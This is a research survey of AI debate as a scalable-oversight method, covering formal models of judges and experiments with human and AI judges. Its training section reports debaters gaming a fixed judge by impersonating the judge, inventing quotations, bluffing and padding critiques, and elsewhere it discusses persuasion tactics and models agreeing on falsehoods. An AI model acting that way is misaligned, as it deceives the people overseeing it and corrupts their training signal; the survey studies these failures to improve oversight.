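Many people who judge a debate read all of it and then decide which side made the better case. Several models describe this kind of judging, and they are closer to ordinary reading than protocols in which the judge rules on one step. But their predictions depend on quantities that researchers have to measure, such as the judge's patience and the debaters' persuasiveness, and these may change as debaters improve.

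### True statements that mislead a rational judge

In the *feature debate* of Kovařík and Carey, the world is a long list of facts, called features. The answer to the question is a number that depends on them, such as the probability that caffeine helps students learn. Both debaters give an answer and then take turns revealing features. They can't lie, because the judge could check a disputed feature and penalize the liar. The judge can consider only $N$ features from each side. It reasons perfectly about them, except that it treats them as if nobody had selected them.

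If the facts are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the judge's odds by some factor. Suppose the judge starts at even odds that caffeine helps. Twenty studies each double those odds, and three studies each divide them by eight. All 23 give odds of $2^{20}/8^3$, or 2,048 to 1 in favor, so the right answer is a 99.95 percent probability that caffeine helps. But if each side may present only three studies, Alice shows three of her 20 and Bob shows all three of his. The odds that caffeine helps are then $2^3/8^3$, or 1 to 64.

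| Facts per side | Odds that caffeine helps | Judge's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 64 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| 9 | even | 50% |
| 12 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 20 | 2,048 to 1 | 99.95% |

After his third study, Bob fills his turns with irrelevant facts. Alice's evidence is stronger in total, but she needs many turns to present it. So in the short debates, the judge gets the wrong answer even though both debaters tell the truth and the judge makes no arithmetic errors.

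The debaters' incentives make this worse, because their reward depends on how close their answers are to the judge's final estimate. Kovařík and Carey prove that when the evidence is independent, each debater does best by giving exactly that estimate. So with three facts per side, training would push both debaters to answer 1.5 percent.

Kovařík and Carey suggest modeling a biased judge as starting with the wrong probabilities. If the judge starts at 16 to 1 against caffeine, Alice needs 13 studies instead of nine to reach even odds. Enough evidence still overcomes the bias, provided the judge updates on it. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people did update, but weaker AI models didn't.

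### How long does the debate have to be?

A feature debate always gives the right answer if the question depends on at most $N$ features, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone. With just one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble:

- *Unfair* questions take more facts to argue on one side than on the other. Suppose a law has ten clauses, all of them fine, and the judge starts out giving each a 50 percent chance of being fine. With five facts per side, Alice shows five good clauses and Bob talks about something else. The judge then gives the whole law a 1 in 32 chance of being acceptable. In a one-step debate, Bob would have to name a bad clause, and he would lose.
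- *Unstable* questions keep the judge uncertain until the end, or make each new fact reverse the judge's opinion. In the second case, the last speaker wins.
- *Distracting* questions let a debater stall. Bob might mention that a laboratory lost some of its data, and Alice has to spend a turn explaining that it recovered them. If Bob has enough such points, the judge's patience runs out before Alice can make her case.

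If repeating the debate with the speaking order reversed changes the result a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. This test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but passing it proves little, because in the caffeine and law examples the order makes no difference and the judge is still badly wrong.

A judge who knows how much evidence is missing can do better. If debaters present their strongest evidence first, none of Alice's unseen studies can be stronger than the last one she showed. After three studies per side, 17 remain unseen. If all 17 were Alice's, they could multiply the odds by up to $2^{17}$, turning 1 to 64 into 2,048 to 1, so the judge should conclude that the debate hasn't settled the question.

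Short debates can also be accurate if the importance of the features falls off quickly. Suppose the first feature can move the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, and so on, and each argument reveals one binary digit of one feature. Either debater can then limit the judge's error to $(n+2)/2^{n+1}$ by making $n(n+1)/2$ arguments. The limit is 11 percentage points after 15 arguments per side and 0.6 points after 55. These figures use the bound from the paper's proof, because the simpler bound in its main text is too low for short debates. Kovařík and Carey leave open which real debates have either this property or independent evidence.

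### A judge who knows the evidence is selected

In the law example, a more suspicious judge would wonder why Bob never mentioned a bad clause. If Bob had known of one, he would have pointed it out, so his silence is good evidence for the law.

Economists have studied judges who reason this way. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) finds that competition between informed parties typically reveals the truth in every equilibrium, though it also cites settings in which competition reduces disclosure. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) includes a simple case in which either party can prove the truth at no cost, so whichever party the truth favors will prove it. This resembles the result for feature debates that are long enough, and it fails in the same way if the proof is longer than the judge can read.

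A judge with little time can still learn something from how freely each side can choose its evidence. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. One economist can cite 32 historical examples and the other only eight, but the politician doesn't know which economist has more and has time to check only four from each. Both can supply four, so counting the examples they present won't show which side has more.

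The solution is for the politician to publish in advance a random ranking of all possible sets of four examples. The economist who submits the higher-ranked set wins. The economist with more evidence can choose from 35,960 sets and the other from 70, so the one with more evidence wins with probability 35,960/36,030, or 99.8 percent.

This rule measures how many examples each side has, regardless of their strength. In the caffeine debate, with three studies per side, it would favor Alice 99.9 percent of the time. If each of her 20 studies multiplied the odds by only 1.2 instead of doubling them, the full evidence would favor Bob by about 13 to 1, but the rule would still pick Alice. The judge needs to know in advance how likely a side with many arguments is to be right. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even with that knowledge, deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so it is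 probably infeasible for large problems in general.

### Ratings for judges and debaters

Another approach ignores the content of the arguments and predicts verdicts from skill. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the judge's rating is $E_J$ and the debaters' rating is $E_D$, the judge picks the correct side with probability

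$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_D-E_J)/400}}.$$

A judge is right 50 percent of the time when the ratings are equal and 64 percent of the time when its rating is 100 points higher. These ratings measure only skill at debate. Engels and colleagues relate them to general ability with a line that is flat at both ends. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, and above some higher level, further ability doesn't help. In between, each extra point of general rating adds a fixed number of points to the debate rating.

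The slope strongly affects how often the judge is right. If a judge and the debaters start with equal debate ratings, and the judge's slope is 0.5, a 200-point rise in the judge's general rating raises its debate rating by 100. If the debaters' slope is zero, the judge is then right 64 percent of the time, however much the debaters' general ability has improved. But if their slope is also 0.5 and their general rating has risen by 400, their debate rating has risen by 200, and the judge is right only 36 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss.

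In the experiments, the debaters' slope was close to zero, and stronger judges usually did better. This is encouraging, but the tests used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and the models are now old. For debaters rated 400 points above the judge in general ability, the same fitted lines give an estimated success rate of 51.7 percent, barely better than chance, even if models of intermediate ability help to bridge the gap.

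A single rating per debater also doesn't show whether the truth is easier to defend. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) therefore rated each debater separately for arguing the correct answer and the incorrect one. If a model rated 1600 for correct answers and 1500 for incorrect ones debates a copy of itself, the Elo formula predicts that the correct side wins 64 percent of the time. Training that adds 300 points to both ratings makes the model much more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy stays at 64 percent because it rises only when the gap between the two ratings widens.

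The gap did widen with persuasiveness in that study, and judges became more accurate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found only weak evidence of the same effect. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes measuring the advantage of honesty directly. If a judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the advantage is $\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.6 \approx 0.29$.

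Even separate ratings may not be stable. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs, so a rating measured on one set of questions may not apply to another. Oracle theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the judge's answer depends only on the question, however persuasive the debaters are. A rating model drops that assumption, but developers would have to remeasure the ratings whenever training changes the debaters.

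### What if the debaters can change their minds?

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with a cooperative alternative. Two models start with different answers, one of which is correct, and look for the *crux* of their disagreement, the specific premise or inference they dispute. After each turn, either model may adopt the other's answer, which debate does not allow. The judge rules once the models agree or run out of turns.

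One of the paper's theorems says that a sufficiently weak judge does at least as well with cooperation as with debate if the models are well calibrated, meaning roughly that their confidence matches how often they are right. It makes four assumptions about the judge:

1. The judge is less capable than at least one of the models.
2. If the models agree, the judge almost always accepts their answer.
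3. If they still disagree, the judge almost always picks one of their two answers.
4. In that case, the judge's chance $q$ of picking the correct answer never falls as the judge becomes more capable, and it is 1/2 for a judge with no ability.

A short calculation shows which of these matter most. Let $T$ be the probability that the models agree on the truth, $F$ the probability that they agree on the false answer, and $D$ the probability that they never agree. If we ignore the small error probabilities and use the same $q$ for both methods, the judge's accuracy is $T+qD$ with cooperation and $q$ with debate. The difference is

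$$T+qD-q=(1-q)\,T-q\,F.$$

Cooperation is therefore better when $T/(T+F)$ is greater than $q$. In other words, the models have to be right more often when they agree than the judge is after a debate. Suppose they agree on the truth in 60 percent of cases and on the false answer in 36 percent. Cooperation then raises the accuracy of a judge with $q=50\%$ to 62 percent, but lowers that of a judge with $q=70\%$ to about 63 percent.

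The result depends mostly on the second assumption, which lets the models decide the answer whenever they agree. Under the fourth, debate before a very weak judge amounts to a coin toss. The crux doesn't affect the comparison, because the theorem doesn't assume that the judge finds a narrower dispute easier to settle. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that weak judges benefit from seeing an isolated disagreement.

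The lemma meant to show that calibration makes the models agree on the truth is false as stated. It scores a model by the squared difference between its confidence in the correct answer and its choice, which counts as 1 if it chooses that answer and 0 if it doesn't. A model that is certain of the wrong answer gets a perfect score because both values are 0, and the lemma would then imply that this model is never wrong.

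The lemma does hold if the score compares a model's confidence in its own answer with whether that answer is right, provided the model always picks the answer it finds more likely. This score is closer to what the experiments measured. If neither model's average score is above $\beta$, then $T$ is at least $1-8\beta$, so $\beta$ must be below 1/16 to guarantee anything better than a coin toss. The four models' average scores were between about 0.24 and 0.27 over all the actions that Jiang and colleagues recorded. These scores make the bound negative, so it guarantees nothing about $T$.

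Cooperation still did better in the experiments, with an average accuracy of 62.1 percent compared with 49.2 percent for debate. But the judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed little. It accepted all but two of the 607 answers on which the models agreed, although more than a third of its final answers were wrong. Such deference would be dangerous if the models agreed on a lie. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally reason reliably and follow instructions, and say that debate is similarly vulnerable to dishonest models. However, cooperation removes the reward that debate gives one model for exposing the other's lie.

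### Learning from the judge's verdicts

The debaters in these models already know how to argue, but real debaters have to learn how from the judge's feedback. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, model this learning as a game that two players repeat many times. A player's *regret* is how much more it could have earned by always making the best move in hindsight. In a zero-sum game such as debate, if both players' average regret shrinks to zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

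Every possible text is a move, so the number of moves $N$ is enormous. In general, an efficient algorithm's regret can still grow with $\sqrt N$, even with a tool that instantly finds the best reply to all past play. Adding random noise to the payoffs before choosing a reply reduces the regret to the order of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ after $T$ rounds. For texts of 1,000 bits, $\ln N$ is about 693, so on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, average regret falls to the order of 0.1 after 70,000 rounds.

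The researchers also added noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5 on 100 reading-comprehension questions. They randomly altered the judge's probabilities before showing them to the debaters, and made the debaters' own writing more random. With both changes, the judge picked the correct answer more often than without noise ($p=0.045$). This is weak evidence, since the sample was small and they tested three versions.

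Deliberate noise of this kind is different from a wrong verdict. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that the repeated-game approach assumes the equilibrium answer is correct. In their own model, the debaters don't know the judge's rule and have to learn it from one verdict per question. In some cases, opposing debaters can't learn the rule at all, while cooperating debaters can learn it after a fixed number of mistakes.

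In this model, wrong verdicts can cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. For any constant $d$ above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that debaters can learn with at most $d$ mistakes if every verdict is right. If $k$ verdicts are wrong, however, every learner can be forced to make on the order of $dk$ mistakes. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the answers themselves, $k$ wrong answers add only slightly more than $k$ mistakes when $k$ is large. If $d$ is 20 and the judge is wrong on 100 of 10,000 questions (1 percent), the debaters could be wrong on around 2,000 (20 percent), up to a constant factor.

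## How accurate are real judges of debates?

In two recent experiments on factual claims, people who read a debate between AI systems picked the right side 58 percent of the time in one and 70 percent in the other. In both, people's answers were more accurate after a debate than before it, but didn't improve after hearing from a single system. Debate made some AI judges considerably more accurate and others less accurate. These results don't test the theorems directly, because nearly all the judges read a whole exchange instead of ruling on one step.

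### Better than what?

The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge may question it. Experimenters often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50 percent. In *open consultancy*, the system argues for whichever answer it prefers. If it is right 75 percent of the time, the same judge scores 75 percent. A debate that makes judges 70 percent accurate would therefore beat the first baseline but not the second. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy by a frontier model.

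Parrish and colleagues (2022) ran the first debate experiments on reading comprehension and found no significant benefit from one or two turns of debate. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with skilled human debaters who could read a story that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on similar questions, and their human judges were up to 88 percent accurate. In the two later studies, judges did better with debate than with a consultant who was wrong half the time. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the human judges' errors with a consultant arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

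When only the debaters can read the story, the honest one can win by quoting the right sentence, and the judge may not have to follow any difficult reasoning. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge stronger ones on mathematics, code and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

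### When does a critic help a weaker judge?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) also tested judges who could see everything they needed. A model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which is the same procedure without the critic. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, with tests or answer keys that showed which solutions were right.

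The judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approves every solution scores badly. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had worked through the problem itself, with the figure for consultancy first and debate second.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Verdicts the judge checked itself |
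|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two differences could easily be due to chance.

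In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at recognizing correct solutions than the judge alone, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic had said. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both missing, we can't tell from these five pairings which matters more.

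The judge's own skill at the task didn't predict whether debate helped. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 percent of the puzzles by itself but benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59 percent of the programming problems and didn't benefit. This comparison is imperfect because the puzzles were much harder. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal add results from mathematics and describe the line between cases where debate helps and cases where it doesn't as a threshold in the judge's capabilities.

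Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while their rejection rate for correct ones barely changed. This is useful for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it. But the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's own, so they mostly adopted what the critic knew. The critic was also free to agree with correct solutions and was not trained to win. The experiment therefore shows how well a judge can use a fairly honest critic, whereas the theorems allow for an opponent who will say anything.

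Rebuttals made almost no difference, at least for judging finished answers. In these pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening position gave the same verdict as with the full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time.

### People judging contested and unfamiliar claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge factual claims about the disease, including claims about how well cloth masks work compared with surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds and cited sources, and the judge could question the debaters.

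Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that few non-experts know about, such as mirror life. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. In both studies, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
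|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, all judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| COVID-19 claims, skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Unfamiliar technical topics | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and skeptical judges. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for the mainstream group only because consultancy made that group less accurate. When a wrong consultant contradicted judges who had started with the right answer, half of them abandoned that answer. This is good evidence that an opponent protects people from a misleading adviser, although debate's advantage over consultancy wasn't statistically significant among skeptics alone.

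The 16-point gain in the other study is less impressive because the judges started below chance. Random guessing would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points on average. With about 100 people per condition, their final accuracy of 57.6 percent is also not clearly different from the 50 percent expected by chance.

Judges' more confident verdicts were more often correct. In Carro and colleagues' combined data on individual debates and group discussions, judges were right 61 percent of the time after reading the debate. They reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 in 28 percent of verdicts, and 75 percent of those were correct. Weighting votes by confidence gave groups an accuracy of 65 percent, while discussion did not improve accuracy.

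Rahman and colleagues also found that debate made judges' confidence more realistic. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Someone who always reports 50 percent confidence gets 0.25, so even after debate the judges were far too sure of themselves.

### Persuasion and confirmation bias

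A debater may also win through presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. That side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. On average, these tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

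The study was too small to establish an effect for any single tactic. The researchers kept only manipulations that changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. Training would also select for persuasive tactics, but both debaters could then use them. Only one side used them in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the effects would cancel.

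Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, can affect judges who trust the system they are checking. Recchia and colleagues began with an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. The result seemed to show that people could find the model's mistakes by questioning it.

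A simpler explanation, suggested by the transcripts, is that some people may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. On questions of factual knowledge, people who gave the right answer had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Accuracy was highest when people hadn't asked anything.

Suppose a person knows 30 percent of the answers and accepts a model's answer to every other question. If the model is right 70 percent of the time, independently of what the person knows, the pair is right $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 79$ percent of the time, even if the person never finds a flaw in the model's reasoning. The benefit disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, since they may also have asked more about harder questions.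 No similar pattern appeared for questions about long stories, which people couldn't answer from prior knowledge.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments:

1. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69 percent of the time, and those who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73 percent of the time. The second figure wasn't significantly below the model's own.
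2. In the second, 106 people judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They knew that the model was usually right, and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received suggestions from the model about what to check. They were right 73 percent of the time with the suggestions and 74 percent without. Accepting every answer would have given 75 percent.

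After their research, people in both groups of the second experiment were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts thought only 39 percent of the model's suggestions on those questions would have pointed a non-expert in the right direction. The research helped somewhat, since people's confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, but they couldn't tell the two apart well enough to do better than if they had simply accepted the model's answers.

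This second experiment had no opposing debater to find the contrary evidence that people missed, so it is better evidence against giving a judge a search engine and a checklist than against debate. The first experiment was closer to debate, but its two sides never replied to each other.

### Can a model replace the human judge?

If a trained model replaces the human judge, as Irving and colleagues expected for most debates, the oracle in the theorems becomes a learned approximation of human judgment. A guarantee then applies to the answers that this model approves, whether or not people would approve them. Debaters can easily query a model judge many times, which helps them learn to predict it, as the theorems require. But a dishonest debater can use the same access to search for the judge's mistakes.

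A model can match human judges' average accuracy without reaching the same verdicts. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o was right 69.8 percent of the time after debate, almost the same as the human judges, but it agreed with them on only 67.9 percent of verdicts. Two judges with this accuracy and independent errors would agree 58 percent of the time, so GPT-4o and the humans shared some mistakes, but each was often right where the other was wrong. Replacing these people with GPT-4o would lower average accuracy only slightly, but it would change about a third of the verdicts, which matters if a developer treats human verdicts as the definition of correct.

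When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and beliefs of individual participants, its accuracy in judging the claims rose to 78.5 percent, well above that of the people it was imitating. Its agreement with them after debate did not rise, so the personas did not make it a better model of the human judges.

Carro and colleagues found that models often judged more accurately than people but gained less accuracy from the debate. GPT-5.2 was right 85 percent of the time before reading the debate and 90 percent after. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent. The large models probably knew many of the facts from training, so debate could add little. They would lose that advantage on questions beyond their knowledge, and a model that becomes less accurate after a debate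 would be a poor substitute for a human judge.

Using a panel of models as judges improved accuracy only under some conditions. Going from three to seven judges made no reliable difference. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority tended to give in to the majority, whether or not it was right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent in seven-judge panels that mixed different models. The judges in these panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not have come from the mix of models.

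### Training debaters against a fixed judge

The debaters behind these figures had not been trained to beat the judge. Earlier, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that such training could help judges on reading-comprehension questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tracked the judge's accuracy while a Gemini model trained on mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker, fixed Gemini model, and each reward was the average of eight verdicts.

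When Alice trained without an opponent, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily. By 60 percent of the way through training, almost all her solutions included commentary that impersonated the judge or the opposing debater. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Bob criticized each solution, the correlation stayed stable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with Bob, compared with 72.6 percent without him and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained her on the answer key.

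This success depended on limiting Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, he soon won almost every debate by writing long critiques, because the judge mistook length for quality. The researchers think that unless the rules restrict debaters, they will probably learn to exploit current judges. But a word limit can also keep an honest Bob from explaining a subtle error.

A judge may remain accurate and still reward bad behavior. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, Bob bluffed and invented quotations from Alice's solution. Allowing Alice to reply made the judge more accurate, but she learned to use capital letters and make accusations. In another test, Bob learned to recognize correct solutions but improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the right verdict, whereas the theorems assume that an honest debater who knows the truth can convince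 the judge of it.

It is unclear how much the opponent has to learn. In preliminary runs of the Gemini experiment, a critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than having no critic. But *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, which selected the best of several answers instead of training a model, got almost all the benefit from an ordinary prompted critic. That study used only 28 questions, though, and its method put less pressure on the judge than full training would.

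A program could catch invented quotations by searching the original text for them, but a genuine quotation can still mislead, as Ought's film reviews showed. The debaters in the COVID-19 study cited sources, but the researchers didn't test how much the citations helped, or whether judges would have been more accurate if a program had verified the quotations.

### How closely do the experiments match the theorems?

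Each experiment has a rough counterpart among the formal models.

| Experiment | Closest model of the judge | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-story debates | Kovařík and Carey's judge, who learns facts from the debaters | Debaters can also argue and mislead |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | A fast algorithm that reads two or more messages | The judge makes mistakes, and the critic doesn't play to win |
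| Rahman and colleagues; Carro and colleagues | Kovařík and Carey's judge, starting with biased beliefs | People don't update their beliefs perfectly |
| Liu and colleagues | A judge with systematic errors | The errors depend on presentation as well as on the question |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | Zhang and colleagues' person who checks a single AI system | Nobody knows how reliable each check is |
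| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | A stochastic oracle, asked eight times | The judge rules on a whole solution |

None of them closely matches protocols like that of Li and colleagues, in which the judge answers one narrow question. The experiments on isolated steps are more relevant to those protocols, but they didn't use trained debaters to choose the steps.

Judges' accuracy in an experiment doesn't refute or confirm a theorem about debate. Accuracy may be low because the debaters played badly or never narrowed their dispute to something the judge could settle. Even when accuracy is high, a better dishonest debater might still find a way to win. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own debaters, who argued for assigned statements and couldn't look for the claims on which judges were weakest.

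Average accuracy also doesn't show whether the judges' errors are random or systematic. Repeating a debate would help if they are random. To tell which they are, researchers would have to report accuracy for each question, with many judges per debate.

Experiments can still show what a theorem's assumptions imply in practice. The one-step protocols define the correct answer as the one the oracle gives. Under that definition, the results on persuasive tactics suggest that the correct answer could depend on which debater used more jargon. In a model that instead compares verdicts with an independent truth, the same 8.6-point shift is an error the protocol has to overcome.
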